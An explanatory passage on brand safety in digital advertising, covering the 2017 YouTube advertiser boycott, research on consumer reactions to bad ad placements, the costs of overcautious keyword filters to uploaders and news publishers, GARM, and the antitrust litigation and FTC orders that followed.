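Google never gave a figure for its loss. On Alphabet's April call, an RBC analyst asked whether the controversy had materially affected advertisers' budgets (Alphabet, 2017). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, replied that conversations with advertisers were very positive, and later estimated that Schindler's team had made thousands of calls to them. Business Insider noted that by July the analysts didn't ask about it, and suggested that losing a few large companies may matter little to a site with thousands of advertisers.

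The auctions help explain why. Suppose three advertisers bid £4, £3 and £2.50 per thousand impressions under the second-price rule. The highest bidder wins and pays £3. If that advertiser leaves, the £3 bidder wins and pays £2.50, so the seller loses 50p rather than £3. Space that a brand had reserved at a fixed price is harder to resell at short notice. But most of the boycotters kept their search ads, and Google's search business was more than eight times the size of YouTube's.

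### What viewers think of the brand

A bad placement can harm an advertiser in two ways. The viewer may think less of the brand, or people who never saw the video may hear about the placement and buy elsewhere. Researchers have tested these effects separately, with very different results.

Bellman, Abdelmoety and colleagues (2018), in *Brand safety*, tested the first in laboratories in Chicago and Austin. They showed 200 American adults eight short videos each: two neutral, two violent, two sexual and two about Isis. Half of the videos were professional and half amateur. The Isis clips came from CNN, Al Jazeera and a research archive of videos that YouTube had removed, and none showed graphic violence. An unskippable seven-second ad ran before each video. The researchers varied the pairings so that each ad ran before every kind of video, and afterwards asked people what they remembered and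 thought of the brands.

| Measure | Ads before neutral videos | Ads before Isis videos |
|---|---|---|
| Named the brand without a prompt | 25.0% | 21.3% |
| Recognised the brand in a list | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Attitude to the brand, from 1 to 6 | 4.44 | 4.53 |
| Intended to buy | 37.7% | 37.9% |

None of the differences between kinds of video was statistically significant. The experiment could detect some effects, because the ads themselves differed clearly on all six measures. But each percentage has a standard error of two or three points, so the experiment could have missed a modest loss of memory for the brand. The drop in recognition from 70 to 63 percent may be real or due to chance.

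The experiment's design may also have masked harm to the brand's image. Each participant saw eight ads and eight videos before answering any questions, and might not have remembered which ad went with the Isis clip. A person at home who sees one ad and then one propaganda video can connect them more easily. On the other hand, participants had to watch attentively in a laboratory, while many people at home would have skipped the ad.

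Bellman and colleagues cite another experiment on ads before extremist YouTube videos, which found no effect on whether people considered the brand honest or trustworthy. They also cite experiments with ads in the middle of television programmes. People remembered fewer of the brands advertised during violent or sexual programmes and, in one experiment, chose fewer of those brands' discount coupons. Violence may distract viewers from whatever comes next, which would explain why ads shown first aren't affected. The Mercedes-Benz ad that The Times found appeared a few seconds into *Beautiful Nasheed*, so the finding of no effect may not apply to it.

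Two studies that Smith and colleagues cite, by Lee, Kim and Lim (2021) and Johnson, Voorhees and Khodakarami (2023), did find that offensive surroundings made ads less effective and hurt the brand's reputation. The evidence on viewers is therefore mixed, and the best-supported exception is short ads that run before a video.

### What customers do when they hear

Far more people hear about a bad placement than see it. In *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash*, Ahmad, Sen and colleagues (2024) measured how customers react to hearing about one.

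Researchers offered 4,039 Americans a choice of $25 gift cards from six companies. They then told some participants that ads from the company they had chosen had recently appeared on misinformation websites, and let everyone choose again. Among participants who were not told this, 4 percent switched to another card. The information raised switching by 13 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 10 to 16).

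| What participants learned | Extra switching, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Their chosen company's ads appeared on misinformation sites | 13 |
| The same, and that ad platforms play a large part in placing ads there | 10 |
| How all six companies ranked for appearing on such sites | 8 |
| Only that ad platforms place companies' ads on such sites | 3 |

By their own earlier ratings, participants who switched gave up about 39 percent of the card's value to them, or $9.85. Frequent customers of a company were less likely to leave it than occasional ones. People who knew about the platform's part still punished the company, as the second line of the table shows, and this result matters most for the 2017 argument between Google and its advertisers. When participants learned only about the platforms, more of them clicked on a petition against the platforms, but a consumer has few ways to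 punish an ad exchange.

The experiment measured one choice between gift cards of equal face value, made minutes after participants heard the news. The researchers told everyone in the treated groups about a placement, but most customers never hear about one. If 1 percent of a company's customers heard and reacted as the participants did, the company would lose 0.13 percent of its purchases. If a front-page story reached 20 percent, it would lose 2.6 percent. The harm depends mainly on publicity, and the effect may fade as people forget.

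Many companies don't know that their ads appear on misinformation sites. Ahmad and colleagues recorded ads on 5,485 websites from 2019 to 2021, including 1,276 that published misinformation. Among the hundred most active advertisers, about 80 percent of those that used digital ad platforms in a given week appeared on misinformation sites that week, compared with 8 percent of those that didn't. Companies that use the platforms may buy more ads, though the link held when the researchers allowed for industry and trends over time. They also surveyed 442 managers and executives. Only 20 percent thought their company's ads had appeared on such sites, but among those who asked for a check and whose companies were in the data, 81 percent worked for companies whose ads had. Only 41 percent of respondents expected consumers to react.

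Marketing staff take the risk more seriously. Smith and colleagues report that Johnson, Voorhees and Khodakarami surveyed more than 200 decision-makers at companies that each spend over $10 million a year on ads, who said they would pay nearly 50 percent more for a guarantee of safe surroundings. For the bicycle retailer, that would add about £5,000 to the £10,000 it spent on 3.3 million impressions. At Schindler's rate of one bad placement in 100,000, the guarantee would prevent 33 bad placements, at about £150 each. At a rate of 1 percent, it would prevent 33,000, at 15p each. People often promise more in a survey than they later spend, but even half that premium would be a lot to pay to avoid 33 bad placements.

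### Procter & Gamble's $100 million

Procter & Gamble, by contrast, reported no slowdown in growth after cutting more than $100 million of digital advertising from April to June 2017, according to Fox Business' *P&G Cuts More Than $100 Million in 'Largely Ineffective' Digital Ads*. Jon Moeller, its finance chief, said the company had cut ads that were reaching bots or appearing in places that did nothing for its brands. "We didn't see a reduction in the growth rate," he added, and concluded that the ads had been largely ineffective.

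In AdExchanger's *Pritchard's Progress* (2017), Marc Pritchard, Procter & Gamble's chief brand officer, gave brand safety as the first reason for the cut, which the interviewer dated to March. The company had also reduced its list of sites from thousands to hundreds. Pritchard called it "an interesting experiment that worked".

P&G described no comparison group that kept the old ads, so its $100 million cut wasn't a strict experiment. The cut was also small for such a large advertiser, at about 4 percent of the $2.45 billion that the research firm Kantar Media estimated P&G spent on American advertising, a figure that left out some digital platforms. Sales of detergent and nappies can take months to respond to advertising, so the cut would have had little effect on a single quarter's sales even if the ads had worked.

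Marketing Edge (2018) reported that the company cut $200 million of digital spending over the whole of 2017 and moved the money into areas including e-commerce, audio and television. Its ads reached 10 percent more people that year, which AdExchanger (2018) credited to better targeting and the company's relationships with media owners. Pritchard said the company had been showing the same people too many ads and paying for ads shown to bots.

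P&G had reasons to report that it had saved money without losing sales. The investor Nelson Peltz was seeking a seat on its board and wanted to split the company up, and Pritchard was pressing Google and Facebook to accept outside audits of their measurements. But the result matches JPMorgan Chase's experience with its shortened list, and together they are fair evidence that a very large advertiser can give up most of its sites without noticing a difference. It is unclear how much of P&G's saving came from avoiding offensive pages, because Moeller did not separate those from the bots.

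### YouTube's uploaders

When advertisers left YouTube, uploaders who had posted nothing offensive also lost income. Uploaders usually received 55 percent of ad revenue, so a loss of $750 million would have cost them about $412 million and Google about $338 million. The real loss was probably much smaller, but uploaders would still have borne the larger part of it.

Pichai told investors in April 2017 that Google was being "very careful" to make sure uploaders could still earn money. Alphabet does not publish its total payments to uploaders. In July it listed the cost of acquiring content, mainly for YouTube, among the reasons its expenses had risen, which suggests that these payments kept growing. But that cost also includes content that YouTube licenses, and particular channels could have lost a lot of income even if total payments rose.

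The higher threshold of 2018 took little from each of the smallest channels, since even the roughly 60,000 views a year needed to reach 4,000 hours of watch time earn only about $50. A channel with few subscribers and one very popular video could lose more, because a million views that would have earned its owner about $840 might now earn nothing.

Larger channels were more exposed to Google's labels. Google did not publish how many acceptable videos its software wrongly marked unsafe for ads in spring 2017. For somebody who lives on ad revenue, one wrong label on a popular video can matter more than the whole boycott.

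Wrong labels also harm some people more than others. Smith and colleagues describe a study by Bishop (2021) of the software that brands use to choose influencers, people paid to promote products to their online followers. One program based its "family friendly rating" on a list of words that included "queer" and "gay", so it systematically gave lower ratings to LGBTQ people who used those words to describe themselves. They also cite Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), who found that Perspective, a tool that scores how toxic a text is, unfairly penalised LGBTQ influencers' posts. Neither study measured lost income, and Perspective is mainly used to moderate comments, but both show how a filter can unintentionally cause someone to lose work.

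### News publishers

Newspapers report on violence, disease and extremism, and filters that use lists of blocked words treat such reports much like the things they describe. For example, Smith and colleagues note that a filter can block an article on advances in breast cancer research because it contains the word "breast". If the DSP declines to bid, the newspaper sells the space to another bidder, usually for less, or doesn't sell it. If a blocking tag stops the ad after the auction, the advertiser normally bears the cost instead.

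One advertiser's list of blocked words does little damage, but many advertisers block the same subjects, so a war report can lose most of its bidders. A newspaper may then earn less from a story it sent a correspondent to cover than from a recipe.

The verification firms' more advanced software still marks a great deal of news as risky. Smith and colleagues found that on sites that concentrate on breaking and general news, 52 percent of articles were rated unsafe by at least one of three firms, compared with 44 percent across all the articles. Each advertiser decides which ratings to act on, so these figures don't measure how many articles lost ads. The firms often disagree, so a publisher could lose one advertiser and keep another only because the two use different firms. Oracle, for instance, rated a Forbes article about crime unsafe, while IAS gave it a low risk of violence and DoubleVerify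 considered it safe.

The best-known estimate of the money lost comes from CHEQ, which in 2020 put American news publishers' losses from mistaken or overcautious keyword blocking at $2.8 billion. They had earned $12 billion from digital ads in 2019, so on CHEQ's figures they missed about 19 cents of every dollar they could have made. CHEQ sold ad-verification technology, so it had a commercial interest in showing that its rivals' methods were crude. The estimate is also too high if it values each blocked ad at the full price, because another advertiser often buys the space and the publisher loses only the difference in price.

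Publishers now have fewer visitors to help make up the difference. Smith and colleagues cite a 2025 report that visits from Google had fallen 7 percent in a year, as AI features in search answered more questions on Google's own pages. A fall of that size removes about as many ad impressions as blocking one article in fourteen.

### An ad in the wrong place, or no ad in the right one

A filter that catches more bad placements will usually refuse more good ones. Take 100 million impressions, of which 1,000 are on offensive videos, as Schindler's rate implies. Suppose a filter catches all 1,000 and wrongly refuses only one acceptable impression in a thousand:

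99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 acceptable impressions refused

The filter would withhold about a hundred ads from acceptable videos for every ad it kept off an offensive one. At £3 per thousand impressions, the refused space would be worth £300 in a £300,000 campaign, so the advertiser would hardly notice the difference and could spend the money elsewhere.

An advertiser does best to refuse a page whenever

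p × H > V

where p is the chance that the page is unacceptable, H is the expected harm if an ad runs there, and V is how much more this impression is worth than the next one available. Suppose a bad placement has one chance in a million of causing a scandal that costs £1 million. Then H is £1. If V is a tenth of the £3 price per thousand, or 0.03p per impression, the advertiser should refuse any page with more than about one chance in 3,300 of being unacceptable. P&G and JPMorgan Chase saw no change after dropping most of their sites, which suggests that for big advertisers V is close to zero. They then have reason to refuse almost anything doubtful. The newspaper's income doesn't appear in the formula, because the advertiser doesn't bear that loss.

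| Who bears the cost | Ad beside unacceptable content | Ad withheld from acceptable content |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | A small chance of a costly scandal | Very little, if similar readers are available elsewhere |
| Google | Withdrawals, which hardly showed in its revenue | Its share of the ad, unless another advertiser takes the space |
| Uploader | Lower income when advertisers leave the platform | The larger share of the lost ad |
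| News publisher | Little, unless its own page is the offensive one | A lower price, or no sale |

Companies that classify their own pages have the opposite incentive. Vargo, Hopp and Agarwal (2024), which Smith and colleagues also cite, found that wrong brand-safety ratings on Reddit were especially common in its busiest forums, where the site stood to earn the most from ads. Google has a similar incentive when it labels popular videos.

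Money that leaves a newspaper stays in advertising, since the retailer's ad runs on another publisher's page. But publishers that cover war, crime and illness repeatedly lose that money, and it doesn't always go to better sites. Ahmad and colleagues quote an industry estimate that American advertisers send $1 to misinformation sites for every $2.16 they send to legitimate newspapers.

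## May advertisers set common rules or withdraw together?

An American advertiser may decide alone where its ads run, but the law is less settled on whether advertisers may decide together. X, formerly Twitter, sued a group of advertisers over an alleged boycott and lost in March 2026, but has appealed. The six biggest agency groups have accepted orders that limit what they may agree with one another about brand safety, though no court has decided whether their earlier agreements were illegal.

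### Why advertisers wanted a shared standard

Advertisers withdrew separately in 2017, and each set its own terms for returning. Without shared definitions of unsafe content, an advertiser couldn't compare platforms, because a video that counted as unsafe on YouTube might count as acceptable on Facebook.

A single advertiser had little influence over a large platform. *Stop hate for profit* (Hill, 2025), a study of two attempts to influence platforms through advertisers, cites a 2019 statement by Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, that the company's 100 biggest advertisers supplied less than 20 percent of its revenue. That is an average of less than 0.2 percent each.

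The agencies acted first. In April 2018 WPP, Publicis, Dentsu, Omnicom, IPG and Havas formed the Advertiser Protection Bureau within their American trade association, the 4As. That September it published a "Brand Safety Floor", a list of content unfit for any ad, as PPC Land reports.

In 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack on Facebook. New Zealand advertisers then boycotted the platform and persuaded the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), an international trade body, to urge brands everywhere to hold platforms to account. That June the WFA founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which brought together large advertisers, the six agency groups, and platforms including YouTube, Facebook and Twitter.

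### The floor and the levels above it

GARM published the first version of its standard in September 2020. The standard set a floor, which covered content that should carry no ads, such as terrorism, hate speech, piracy, illegal drugs and explicit sexual material. GARM graded sensitive content above the floor by risk. For example, it rated informative sexual content low risk. Each advertiser chose how much risk to accept.

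With such a scale, the bicycle retailer might accept a road-safety lesson about crashes and refuse an action film full of them, while a video-game company might accept both. Neither would advertise on a video below the floor.

GARM also pressed platforms to let outsiders verify their figures, because advertisers complained that Facebook and others were checking their own. The platforms sent GARM annual reports on how they applied the standard, though some people in the industry doubted that they fully complied.

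Hill mainly criticises the standard for encouraging platforms to remove too much. GARM judged platforms partly on how few ads ran beside harmful content and how well they removed that content, so a cautious platform had reason to take down acceptable videos too. Hill cites Griffin's *From brand safety to suitability* (2023) on how advertisers' standards disproportionately affect already marginalised groups.

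In June 2022 GARM added misinformation to the floor. People disagree much more about what counts as misinformation than about what counts as piracy, and this addition later became central to the American government's case.

### The Facebook boycott of July 2020

Civil rights groups, including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP, organised the Facebook boycott a month after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis. Their campaign, Stop Hate for Profit, asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook during July and made nine demands of the platform, mostly about hate speech and support for people who suffer harassment. About 1,100 advertisers joined, including 200 large corporations.

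Hill reports an estimate that those corporations' advertising was worth about $7 billion to Facebook. If that was a yearly figure, pausing all of it for one month would have withheld about $580 million, less than 3 percent of the $21 billion Facebook took in that quarter. Facebook's revenue did not dip. An activist Hill interviewed said some participants had also cut less than they implied.

Facebook still created a senior civil rights post, promised an independent audit, began labelling some contentious posts and banned Holocaust denial. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had said that a threat to a small part of its revenue would not change its policies. Hill says the boycott added to wider public criticism that led to these changes. This seems right, because the lost revenue was too small to explain them.

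| | GARM | Stop Hate for Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | A trade body, with agencies and platforms as members | Civil rights groups |
| Method | Shared definitions and annual reports | A public pause in spending |
| Main result | A standard that big platforms agreed to use | Specific changes at Facebook |
| Main weakness | Little independent proof of compliance | Almost no financial pressure |

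The two efforts also hindered each other. When campaigners criticised Facebook, the company cited its GARM membership as evidence that it met advertisers' standards, although GARM had not asked for most of what the campaigners wanted.

Hill's account draws on more than 100 documents and eight interviews. The interviews ended in August 2020, before GARM published its standard, so they provide little evidence of how the standard worked in practice. The study doesn't measure whether either effort reduced the number of ads beside hateful posts.

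### X's lawsuit

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. X alleges that at least 18 GARM members stopped advertising there in November and December 2022, that dozens more cut their spending, and that they coordinated this through GARM. X sued on 6 August 2024, less than a month after Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing GARM of coordinating against disfavoured outlets. The WFA closed GARM three days after the lawsuit was filed.

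Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that decides on its own to stop buying ads has made no agreement, even if its competitors stop in the same week. The advertisers told the court that X had not named anyone who made an agreement, or said when or where one was made. The WFA said members were free to ignore its standards.

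Advertisers also had their own reasons to leave. In *Delusion of Collusion*, House Judiciary Committee Democrats wrote that Musk cut the number of safety engineers by 80 percent and the content moderation team by half within days of taking over. Eighteen withdrawals in two months could therefore reflect either a plan or separate reactions to the same news. Evidence that one company made its withdrawal conditional on another's would help show which it was.

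Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case on 26 March 2026 without settling that dispute. According to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*, she found that even a group boycott of the kind X described would not have broken antitrust law. She reasoned that X had not alleged that the advertisers meant to help a rival platform corner the market, and that they had "merely decided that they would not buy from X" without trying to stop anyone else from advertising there.

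Boyle saw nothing here like a more typical illegal boycott, in which established shops might press a manufacturer to stop supplying a cheaper competitor. She dismissed most of the claims with prejudice, so X could not amend them and try again. She dismissed the claims against some foreign companies only because her court lacked jurisdiction over them. JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company's antitrust lawsuit* reported that she also dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble, without reaching its merits, because it had no connection with her district.

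X appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, and John Yun, a law professor, supported it in a brief. *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* (Yun, 2026) cites three Supreme Court cases to argue that a boycott can harm a seller directly, even if none of the seller's rivals takes part. For example, if all the large advertisers secretly agreed to bid no more than £2 per thousand impressions on one platform, the platform would lose money because its buyers had stopped competing, whether or not another platform gained. X's case is harder because its advertisers were not obviously bargaining for a lower price.

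The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, supported neither side. In its view, Boyle failed to separate whether the alleged boycott reduced competition from whether that reduction caused X's losses. The institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* explains that a court considering the cause of the losses should assume that the boycott reduced competition. On that assumption, X has alleged the right kind of loss. But the institute took no position on whether the boycott harmed competition, so X could win this point and still lose the case.

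X and the WFA settled in July 2026. Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026) reported that the WFA promised not to revive GARM or create a similar programme. The settlement did not end the case against the advertisers. In August the US Justice Department backed X's effort to revive that case, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). In November Mars, CVS, Nestlé and others asked the appeals court to leave the dismissal in place.

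### The government's case against the agencies

X had accused customers of refusing to buy from it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, instead accused agencies of agreeing on part of the services they compete to sell to advertisers.

In September 2025 the FTC allowed Omnicom and IPG to merge under an order that bars the combined company from coordinating with other agencies on placements for political or ideological reasons. On 15 April 2026 the FTC and eight states filed a complaint against WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, and announced settlements with all three the same day. Havas later accepted a similar order. The FTC says the court has since approved the orders for all four.

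The FTC argues that before 2018 each agency group developed its own brand-safety tools and competed to offer clients better or cheaper ones, and that the groups had less reason to do so once they adopted a common minimum standard. A vice-president of the 4As said agencies "have to put competition aside" on safety, and a GroupM executive described GARM as a place to forget rivalries. The six groups handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion spent through American agencies and media buyers in 2023, or 52 percent, so a publisher all six avoided would lose access to a large part of the market.

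The FTC also argues that the floor cut off lawful opinions. It cites a message in which GARM's leader gave the conservative site Breitbart as an example of why the definition of misinformation should cover selective use of facts. It alleges that conservative publishers' ad sales fell dramatically around the time GARM added the misinformation category. The Breitbart message should trouble even defenders of brand safety, because it suggests that somebody wrote a supposedly general rule with a particular publisher in mind.

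The fall in sales is weaker evidence. Publishers can lose ads for many reasons, so a decline that coincides with a new rule doesn't prove the rule caused it. The FTC also chose the quotations, and the agencies never answered them at trial. With a floor, agencies could still have competed on price, accuracy in detecting bad pages, and advice about everything above the floor. Shared definitions may also have helped clients compare those services.

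Defenders of the advertisers start from companies' freedom to choose where their ads appear. The Cato Institute's *Judge Tosses Musk's Antitrust Suit Against Departing X Advertisers* argues that nobody benefited improperly when companies left X and that consumers suffered no harm. That answers X's suit well but the FTC's less completely, because an advertiser that relied on its agency may never have chosen the brand-safety floor.

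### What the WPP order allows

The most useful document for an advertiser is the FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), which binds WPP's American media-buying business, now called WPP Media. It restricts choosing publishers on three grounds: their political or ideological views, including whether somebody calls their reporting misinformation; whether they meet journalistic standards set by an outside body; and their commitment to diversity.

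| Action in the United States | May WPP do it? |
|---|---|
| Agree with another agency to restrict buying from a publisher's news or political commentary | No |
| Steer clients' ads with its own list of "misinformation" sites | No |
| Agree with an outside body to refuse clients' requests on any of the three grounds | No |
| Discuss with a client where that client's ads should run | Yes |
| Build a list on any of the three grounds because a client expressly asked for it | Yes |
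| Offer that client's political list to another client | No |

The order does not bind WPP's clients. The bicycle retailer can still refuse to advertise on a particular site for any reason, including a political one, and have WPP add the site to a blocklist or leave it off an allowlist. But WPP can't give it a list that another client drew up on political grounds. A bank with a large marketing department can easily write its own list, while a small retailer that used to rely on its agency's judgment now has to give explicit instructions.

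The order is narrower than the FTC's announcement, which described a ban on agreements setting common brand-safety standards. The order's ban on agreements between agencies covers a publisher's news and its political or social commentary. An agreement to avoid pornography would fall outside the ban, though ordinary antitrust law would still apply. The order also exempts purchases made by DSPs and doesn't require WPP to stop using a platform because of the platform's own policies. Google can therefore keep applying its three inventory types to every advertiser on YouTube, but the agencies may not agree on an equivalent rule for political news.

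The order is unclear on the kind of content that started the 2017 boycotts. Isis propaganda and neo-Nazi songs express ideological views, and the order's only stated exception to the three grounds is for fraudulent content. WPP could probably exclude such videos for all its clients because they are violent or illegal, but a cautious agency would ask each client for written instructions.

The order lasts ten years, with a compliance monitor for the first five. WPP pays the monitor and may appoint one of its own employees, but FTC staff must consent to the choice. Each year WPP must report how many times each publisher appears on lists that clients requested on political grounds. The reports let the FTC check whether WPP is following the order, but they also show a government agency which publishers private companies avoid on political grounds.

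### What no court has decided

WPP settled without a trial and without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations. The judge's approval made the settlement order enforceable but did not establish that the common floor was illegal. To file the complaint, the FTC needed only "reason to believe" that the companies were breaking the law or were about to break it. One commissioner voted to file, and the only other commissioner did not participate.

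No court has decided whether GARM's members agreed to boycott X. Judge Boyle ruled that X would lose even if they had. If the Fifth Circuit disagrees with her, the case could return to her court, where X would still have to prove the agreement.

Courts have begun to consider how far the First Amendment limits government action against ad boycotts. The FTC investigated Media Matters, a progressive group that had reported on brands' ads appearing beside extremist posts on X. A district court ruled for Media Matters, and the FTC appealed. In April 2026 an FTC lawyer told the appeals judges that the agency was negotiating settlements with targets of its wider investigation of more than a dozen media and advertising groups, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Close to Settlements in Ad Boycott Probe, Lawyer Says* (2026).

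A campaign like the 2020 Facebook boycott would carry more legal risk now. The agency orders don't forbid one, because they leave advertisers free to direct their own spending. Under Boyle's reasoning, a refusal to buy would probably be lawful even if the companies had agreed on it. But hundreds of companies publicly joining the same pause would look much more like an agreement than the scattered withdrawals of 2017 did, and their lawyers would have to advise them while X's appeal is undecided.
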